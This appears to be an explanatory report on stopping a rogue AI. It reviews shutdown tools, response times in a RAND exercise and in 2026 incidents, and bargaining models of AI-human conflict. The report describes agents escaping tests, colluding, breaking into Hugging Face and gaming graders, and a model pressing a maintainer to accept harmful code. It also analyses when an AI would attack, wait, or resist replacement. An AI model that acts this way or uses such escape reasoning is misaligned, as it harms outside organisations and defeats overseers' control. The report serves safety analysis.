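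Long cables pick up much more energy than short ones, so the power grid is more exposed than a chip inside a metal building. Knocking out the grid could still cut off the AI's electricity. But data centres are better prepared for power cuts than most of their neighbours, who would lose power too.

Vermeer therefore requires the attack to harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than people did. Other countries would also have to hold their fire. To Moscow or Beijing, a series of American nuclear explosions overhead would look like the start of a nuclear war, unless Washington had convincingly explained them first. Vermeer thinks these conditions may be extremely unlikely to all hold, particularly for a global attack.

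### Why the internet has no off switch

The aim of disconnecting the internet, which sounds mild by comparison, would be to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and its existing copies from coordinating. This would be difficult because engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and few if any parts are essential to the whole. Vermeer looks at three ways to attempt it.

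Governments could try to interfere with routing, the process by which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A small group of very large companies carries traffic between all the other networks. If these companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. To make that happen, the US government would need to control almost all of them simultaneously, but many are probably based abroad and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also find new routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled.

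The domain name system, or DNS, looks more manageable. It translates memorable names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers operate around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown.

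If DNS were shut down, people would struggle to find anything online, but an AI could use IP addresses directly. As Vermeer observes, "DNS is a solution to a human problem". A shutdown would therefore be a poor weapon against an AI, because it would hurt the defenders most.

Physical disconnection would be more robust. More than 99% of internet traffic between continents reportedly travels through undersea cables, and networks exchange much of their traffic in a few large buildings. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through a collection of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt well over half of all traffic.

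The rest would continue. There are over 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites, connections within countries, and private lines owned by large companies. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Vermeer thinks this would be physically impossible to do in time.

Even an incomplete shutdown could help by slowing an AI's ability to copy itself. If the only link left were a satellite connection carrying 10 million bits per second, copying the same one-terabyte model would take a little over nine days instead of 13 minutes. If an AI needed to copy itself to many more machines before it was safe, that delay could postpone *P*, the point of no return. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because a short message would still arrive almost at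 once.

People would still have to remove the AI from each machine afterwards, and they would have to organise the work without the internet.

### Sending AI to fight AI

A more selective tool would target the rogue AI and leave everything else running. Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised program that people would release after an AI escaped. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system on infected machines and remove it.

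Nobody has shown that either would work against a sophisticated AI, and Vermeer calls the approach speculative. The requirements also conflict. Vermeer wants narrow tools with little or no autonomy, because a more autonomous one could itself escape control. But the hunter would have to reach every machine the rogue AI could reach, recognise it despite its attempts at disguise, and overcome its defences. Improving these abilities would make the hunter more like the AI that people feared.

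Another drawback of vermin is that they would use up computing power that people need. A program designed to keep a computer too busy to run a rogue AI would probably also stop it from running useful software, such as a hospital's appointment system.

These tools are also hard to combine with the others. Hunters need networks to travel through and working computers to run on. An internet shutdown would confine them along with their target, and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy machines they had already cleared. Defenders might do better to release the hunters first and shut down networks only if the hunters failed, but the AI would keep spreading in the meantime.

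### What a shutdown costs the defenders

Shutdown tools that reach more systems do more damage because people and AI systems depend on much of the same equipment. Control Room affects one company's research jobs. Cutting a data centre's power affects all its customers and perhaps its neighbours. Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and industrial control. A widespread electromagnetic pulse could also cut off electricity.

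Vermeer's test for the pulse therefore suits every tool on this scale. A shutdown helps only if it weakens the AI more than it weakens the people fighting it. Engineers hunting for infected machines after an internet shutdown would struggle to share their findings, send out repairs, or get spare parts. The AI would face difficulties too, but it might have prepared for them. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave inactive copies on scattered devices, and waiting would not weaken those copies.

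The damage also slows the decision. OpenAI's staff can reasonably stop a research job when they have been unable to rule out a problem for half an hour. No president would cut a country's power on that basis, and while officials looked for stronger evidence, the AI could spread to more places and make the narrower tools less useful. *R* therefore tends to grow as *P* gets closer. In the Washington exercise, a worldwide shutdown took months even though nobody doubted that the AI was hostile.

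This favours acting early with a tool that does little harm if used by mistake. A company that wrongly stops ten experiments has wasted some money. If it wrongly lets an eleventh continue and that system escapes, a judge or a general may have to make the next decision, with much worse options.

Preparation could reduce the harm done by the destructive tools. Gruetzemacher would prioritize food supplies, the production and delivery of medicines, and backup power, so that people could survive a longer shutdown. Vermeer wants governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and thinks that quickly disconnecting the internet's physical links would require significant changes to how they are built. A system for disconnecting them on command would also be risky, because a hostile government could use it in a war, or a rogue AI could use it to stop its opponents from communicating.

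## How have people responded when a failure was noticed?

People have usually begun to stop a misbehaving AI system within hours of understanding that it was misbehaving, but they have taken from a few days to about seven months to understand that. The evidence comes from an exercise for American officials and from several real incidents, most of which came to light in July 2026.

### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

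*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. Each run lasted two hours. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

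In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide, and are taking control of factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

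In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A president could hardly do both, but the players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

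People can notice an attack at once and still take a week to notice the loss of control that caused it. In the Sable story, people never found out that an AI was responsible and kept giving it more computers. The committee instead risked starting a conflict with the country whose cooperation it most needed.

After the second turn removed the uncertainty, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could organise a large shutdown, which would have to go through the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. The options ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised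 the communications they would need to coordinate. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis.

The players' pessimism partly reflects the scenario they were given. RAND's researchers had decided that the agents would be everywhere by the second turn, so the point of no return might already have passed when the players judged the situation. The researchers also chose the one-week delay, and nobody had to carry out an order. The exercise is useful evidence about which tools officials would want but lack, but it can't show how long a real response would take.

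### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had got out of a test environment broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could solve hacking challenges, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

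OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report that August:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
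- **5 July:** An internal software service had failed under heavy use by agents. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level access to it, took it offline and began rebuilding it with tighter restrictions.
- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed. Just after midnight, agents were on the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.
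- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI had missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. The response of 5 July is perhaps the most instructive. It was quick and would have been a good response to an ordinary security problem, but the incident response managers didn't yet realize that agents were cooperating with one another. The team fixed a damaged service and restarted the tests with the same kind of agents. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting emergency measures too early concerns national networks, but it applies equally to a single company's test.

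Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the discovery "earlier this week", which would be roughly two to five days after agents first got in. Monitoring software that uses AI to sort through alerts had flagged the intrusion. Staff removed the intruders, closed the weakness they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police.

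Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what had happened. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. The safety filters on the commercial models Hugging Face tried first had blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker. The company switched to an open model running on its own computers, and advises other companies to have one ready. This is relevant to any plan to fight AI with AI, because safeguards against misuse delayed these defenders when they most needed speed.

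Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose agents they were, and it contained the intrusion anyway. Unlike the players in RAND's exercise, it didn't have to choose between incompatible responses, because it would have rebuilt the same machines whoever the attacker was. But it couldn't stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could have, but it didn't know that it needed to. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

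The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 Universal Time and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents gained much more access to the company's systems, and one of them solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced.

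In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But according to the August report, the alert came six days after the break-in ended, and after Hugging Face had already announced it.

It's also unclear who ended the attack. In its July statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, while the attack was under way, and couldn't establish why, so the defenders may have had some luck.

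Shutting down everything connected with the agents took much longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of research models by 23 July, and it stopped the remaining training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found another version of the main model and shut that down too. By then, ten days had passed since the alert, and OpenAI had been searching only its own computers.

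Nearly all these details of OpenAI's response come from OpenAI itself. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, not how OpenAI handled it. There were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### The UK test

A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. It was also running hacking challenges with developers' safeguards switched off, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and pressed its maintainer to approve the change.

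On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run, isolated the machines, and cut off internal access to the most capable models. They later worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there.

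AISI's staff could act quickly because they owned the test and the machines and could make the decision themselves. They had also found clear evidence that something was wrong, whereas OpenAI's responders in June had found activity that looked like part of a hacking test. Even so, the agents had already been active for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and relied on a general system that detected the traffic afterwards.

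People outside AISI prevented the worst outcomes before its staff knew anything was happening. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. A more persuasive agent might have found someone less careful and caused harm.

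Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs. That is about one in five of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To study why it had behaved that way, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put the model into simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

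Staff who check a model by reading its reasoning may miss the next failure if they find a calm explanation of why nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Slow to notice, quick to act

The longest delay followed an incident in January that nobody noticed at the time. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three other cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the January case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed.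 It covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Case | Until someone noticed | Who could act | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot Insurgency exercise** | The damage at once, the cause after a week | Government, working through private companies | Recommended isolating systems and cooperating with China | Nobody had to carry it out |
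| **Break-in, at Hugging Face** | About two to five days | Its own staff, but only on its own systems | Removed the agents, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials | Finished within days |
| **Same agents, at OpenAI** | Over 11 days after they got back onto the internet | OpenAI's staff | Stopped the tests, then withdrew the models | 5½ hours to begin, ten days to finish |
| **UK test** | Up to three days | AISI's staff | Ended every run and isolated the machines | One hour |
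| **January test of a Claude model** | About seven months | Anthropic's staff | Told those affected and searched for similar cases | Too late to interrupt anything |

The time to detection (*D*) was longer than the time to react (*R*) in every real case where people still had something to stop. The UK agents were active for up to 72 times as long before the alert as after it. This suggests that better monitoring would have helped these organisations more than a faster off switch.

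A larger emergency might not go the same way. OpenAI and AISI switched off their own tests on their own machines and lost only some research. Hugging Face had only its own systems to clear and repair. Nobody had to find hidden hardware, get a court order or cut power to a hospital. If agents had spread as widely as those in the RAND exercise, stopping them might have been harder than detecting them.

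These agents were also much weaker than the AIs in takeover scenarios such as *AI 2027*, and they were trying to get good marks, not to survive or defeat anyone. Some altered records of their own work, but OpenAI found that they did this to fool the automated grader and saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. People would probably have taken longer to find an AI that was hiding from them.

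The models behind the break-in also ran on OpenAI's own computers while their agents acted elsewhere, so ending the tests stopped the agents. By the earlier estimate, a large model could copy itself out of a data centre in about 13 minutes over a fast connection. These agents had internet access for more than 11 days before the alert. A more capable system that was trying to escape, and had suitable chips waiting for it, might have moved beyond OpenAI's control long before anyone looked.

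Even without escaping, the agents left material that outlasted their runs. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model came across material from the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In the UK test, one agent left public instructions for others, and later agents followed them. Neither case involved a surviving copy of an AI, but after dealing with the first agents, people still had to deal with what those agents had left.

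In one respect, the incidents make AI look more dangerous than it is in everyday use, because the testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, but less so about laboratories, where the most capable models run first, often without those protections.

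These are only the failures that somebody found. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Nobody knows how many more are in logs that no one has searched. Anthropic's wide search is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic, but it came after a narrower search had missed a case.

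### Did anyone heed the warning?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. The attack was visible and survivable, but it would count as a warning shot only if it also made people more careful.

By that standard, OpenAI had several smaller warning shots, and they mostly failed. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, an alert reached responders in June, and in early July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Only the last led to a serious response, and the tests were running again two days later. Each event on its own had an innocent enough explanation, or at least a limited one.

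OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, but this public warning didn't immediately change practice elsewhere either. Four days later, AISI's agents began their own unsanctioned activity in a test with open internet access and no dedicated monitoring. Four days isn't long to redesign a testing programme, but AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

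Over the following months, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In October, AISI (2026) argued in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI announced in July that it was imposing strict controls even though they would slow its research.

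OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate in hindsight, about a system adjusted in response to this attack. An alert alone might not have been enough, since people received one in June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new half-hour limit for ruling out a false alarm addresses that problem more directly, because someone must now justify continuing a test rather than stopping it.

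OpenAI then paused some of its main work twice. On 18 August, according to Axios, the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The September incident is the nearest thing to a test of whether the July warning worked, and the warning seems to have improved response more than prevention. Monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes, compared with more than 11 days in July. Staff stopped the job in under three hours, about half the time they had needed to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. Both were faster, although the September incident was also smaller and simpler. But an agent had got out again, two months after the company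 promised stronger containment.

*Managing frontier AI risk* describes further changes that OpenAI made after the September pause. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the containment continually. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The reforms also include the central system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds. These rules put more weight on prevention, and it is too early to know whether they work. Axios reported that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

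It is less clear how alarmed people should have been. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers behind the Institute for Security and Technology's five-level warning scale, explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends mainly on whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 4, they might also see real harm, concealment, and a system working against its safety mechanisms. The July break-in arguably had all three signs, yet people reversed it within weeks. Officials would have treated it as a crisis if they went by the signs, but as a serious, manageable problem if they went by reversibility. Before the next incident, they will need to decide which matters more.

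Some of the outside pressure has come through the courts. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The signs that staff saw in May and June will presumably matter a lot to that claim. OpenAI itself described many of them, and conceded in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

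If the suit succeeds, companies will have a stronger reason to act on the next internal alert, but they may also have a reason to publish less about it. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned, and much of what outsiders now know comes from OpenAI's decision to share it. METR's investigators had a similar worry, that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data.

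## Would an AI start a fight that it might lose?

Unlike the agents in the July incidents, an AI that wanted to escape human control and could plan ahead would have a reason to estimate its chances of winning before starting a conflict. If it expected to lose, it might cooperate, bargain or wait. The odds of winning therefore affect which conflicts happen as well as how they end.

Political scientists have long studied how states make this choice. War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from doing so. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this work to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate their opponents' decisions, and have roughly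 human-level power. A vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain with people.

### Deals that beat fighting

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the world's computing power, whose total we set at 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*. The losses from fighting itself are *a* for the AI and *h* for people, measured in the same units.

- On average, fighting is worth *p* − *a* to the AI, so it should prefer any larger share to war.
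- Fighting is worth 1 − *p* − *h* to people, so they should prefer any deal that gives the AI less than *p* + *h*.

Any division that gives the AI between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h* is therefore better for both sides than war. In Fearon's example, two sides can split $100, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fixed share of the prize, but the reasoning is the same.

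An AI that is unlikely to win should settle for little. Suppose winning is worth 1 to it and fighting does it 0.1 of harm, whether it wins or loses. If its chance of winning is 0.05, it should settle for nothing rather than fight. If its chance is 0.9, it would demand at least 0.8, but it should still prefer a good enough deal to a war.

This assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon thinks few national leaders have been compulsive gamblers. We can be less confident about an AI. If its goal required nearly all the computing power, half would be almost worthless to it, so it might prefer a small chance of getting everything.

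### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The range of acceptable deals can disappear if each side is optimistic about winning. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.6, people put it at 0.2, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. The AI would accept no less than 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1), and people would offer no more than 0.3 (0.2 + 0.1). No deal satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.4, which is more than the combined 0.2 they would lose by fighting. At least one estimate is wrong, and if people's is right, the AI would be entering a war it had a four-in-five chance of losing.

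Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are unusually likely. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from. People may also assume that an AI will always be docile, and treat their own victory as certain.

The two sides could try comparing what they know, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to bluff or keep secrets. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately, and Japan went on to win. Japan had much better intelligence, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its plans could have made them fail. An AI that had found a serious flaw in a power grid would face the same difficulty, since engineers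 would fix the flaw as soon as the AI proved its threat was real.

### Promises that growing power would break

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose they divide the computing power this year and again next year, and the winner of a war this year takes all of it in both years. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now and will be 0.8 next year. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

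- If people fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5.
- If they wait, they can get at most 1 this year and 0.3 next year, because the AI will then demand at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. That comes to 1.3.

People therefore do better by attacking now. The AI would promise to take only 0.2 each year, which would leave people with 1.6 and still give the AI more than it could expect from a war. But nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. If it expects people to attack, it may strike first, since even a small advantage from surprise is better than none. An AI could therefore start a war with only about a one in five chance of winning, without having misjudged anything.

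Powell (2006) traces several problems of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. Goldstein thinks AI could cause such shifts, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and AI systems may help to improve AI. Slower growth in AI's power would give the two sides more chance to adjust their terms along the way. An off switch is especially hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

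Some AIs might be able to make verifiable promises that people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AIs that bargain with each other by binding themselves to conditional strategies, perhaps using tools that let others inspect how they work. People could also benefit from an AI's verifiable promise, but they couldn't let others inspect their minds in return, and a later government could repeal whatever the current one agreed to. Two AIs might therefore find it easier to reach a deal with each other than with people.

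### Fighting without shared limits

Human enemies often hold back even during a war. They may spare each other's cities, keep the fighting within one region, or refuse to use nuclear weapons. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can settle on such limits without discussing them when there is an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose.

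The familiar limits on war may not work between people and an AI. The AI may have no cities or civilians to spare, and biological weapons wouldn't harm it. Its data centres may be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but without the familiar limits neither has much reason for that trust.

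The prospect of total war could make an AI more reluctant to start one, because fighting could do it more harm. It also means that a minor clash could escalate quickly, and that people might win but suffer more damage than society could survive. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating points of similarity. For example, people could publish a list matching each human city with a computing cluster, or give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica.

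### Would a patient AI wait until it could win?

An AI that expects to become stronger can behave well until an attack is no longer risky, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. If rogue AIs attack only when they expect to win, the weak ones don't attack, and people would lose most open conflicts even if they could defeat most of the rogue AIs in existence.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give limited support to the idea that an AI would wait before attacking. They note that an attacker benefits from delay if it can use the time to plan and still strike first. But people may discover the AI while it waits. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning this year, 50% next year and 90% the year after, and gets nothing if people discover and replace it first. If it waits, its overall chance of winning depends on how likely discovery is.

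| Chance of discovery each year | Attack now | Wait one year | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 20% | 0.7 × 50% = 35% | 0.7 × 0.7 × 90% = 44% |
| **70%** | 20% | 0.3 × 50% = 15% | 0.3 × 0.3 × 90% = 8% |

The AI should wait two years if the risk of discovery is the lower one, and it would then nearly always win. If the risk is the higher one, it should attack immediately, even though it will probably lose. The selection argument therefore applies only to AIs that are better off waiting.

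It also covers only fights that an AI chooses to start. When people discover a rogue AI and try to shut it down, they choose the moment, and the AI may not be ready.

### Why an AI might act early

AI companies constantly replace their models. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more to the owner, who therefore has a strong incentive to switch the first AI off or reprogram it. An AI that expects to be deleted gains nothing from peace, so even a 5% chance of escape may seem worth taking.

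In two studies, researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Models responded by making deliberate mistakes, trying to disable oversight, or trying to copy themselves elsewhere. The tests were artificial, but the models acted without waiting for better odds, even though they were far too weak to win a real conflict.

People who argue that an AI would wait also tend to confuse the growth of AI in general with the growth of one particular AI. Next year's model may have a 90% chance of winning, but that doesn't help this year's model if the two have different goals, because the model that replaces it is then another rival. Waiting makes more sense for an AI that can improve itself or pass on its goals, as Agent-4 tries to do by designing Agent-5.

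An AI could also overestimate its strength. Many of Goldstein's reasons why people might misjudge AI would apply to an AI judging itself, since it would have no earlier wars to learn from either. Fearon writes that small states and groups sometimes fight wars they expect to lose, to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. That would make sense for an AI only if it expected some copies to survive, or cared how people treated later AIs.

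Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that efforts to keep an AI under control could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent, because the AI might see people as a threat to its existence. The table above partly supports this, since a greater risk of discovery leads the AI to attack earlier. But it also lowers the AI's chance of winning from 90% to 20%. If the AI was going to attack eventually, people should much prefer the earlier fight. Totschnig's warning matters more for an AI that would otherwise remain peaceful.

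### Could strong defences deter an AI?

Resilience can make an attack less attractive by lowering the AI's chance of success or increasing its losses from fighting. In the earlier example, the AI demanded at least 0.5 and people offered at most 0.3. If hardened infrastructure reduced the AI's estimate of its chances to 0.4 and raised its losses from fighting to 0.2, it would accept as little as 0.2, making a deal possible.

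People might undo some of this by offering less once they felt safer. Generators and food stores also reduce *h*, the harm war would do to people, which makes people more willing to fight and narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. These preparations would still help if war came, but they don't always make it less likely.

Defences can deter an AI only if it knows about them. A government loses little by announcing that its power stations need a person on the site to restart them. Publishing how its monitoring works would be much less wise, for the same reason that Japan kept its war plans secret.

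Threats of punishment are weaker still. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. Vitalik Buterin hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI, but that depends on the AI having a reasonably good life in peacetime. Even then, an AI that kept growing more powerful might just wait to attack until it could overcome the defences.

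### Legal rights as an alternative to fighting

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable to the AI. They begin with a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
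|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1,000, even though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Giving AIs a right not to be switched off could remove their reason to rebel, but only if there is enough to share. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer from people, who would still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. The AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to rebelling, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to share, but not if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, because people would then keep at most 2,999. The AI would also have good reason to doubt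 that people would go on honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer giving AIs rights that companies already have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court couldn't enforce a treaty between humanity and an AI, since a successful attack might leave no courts, but it could enforce a small sale. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

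In that calculation, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. Trade beats attack only if the discount is less than 0.06% per trade. Billions of quick, small transactions might meet that condition. An AI that thought people would soon take its rights away would discount future trades much more heavily.

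A more serious objection is that rights could delay the fight until the AI was unbeatable. It could trade peacefully, grow rich, buy more computing power, and attack once people could no longer hurt it. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it gained more from attacking than from trading, because even an AI that was better than people at everything could save its time for its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. This argument fails if the AI needs the energy that people live on. They would also make the rights conditional on the AI not building up its ability to harm people, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce that condition.

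They still think rights would reduce the danger on balance, since an early conflict is almost certain in their game without rights. That conclusion depends on the payoffs in the table, and they acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. Even with rights, if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is to attack.

### Who are the two sides?

These models treat humanity as one player and AI as another. A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither side is likely to be unified. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies with identical goals might behave as a single player.

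Treating people as a single player is harder to defend. By Salib and Goldstein's own account, a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would have avoided. A government might also want to keep an agreement with an AI even if the company that owns the AI wants to break the agreement.

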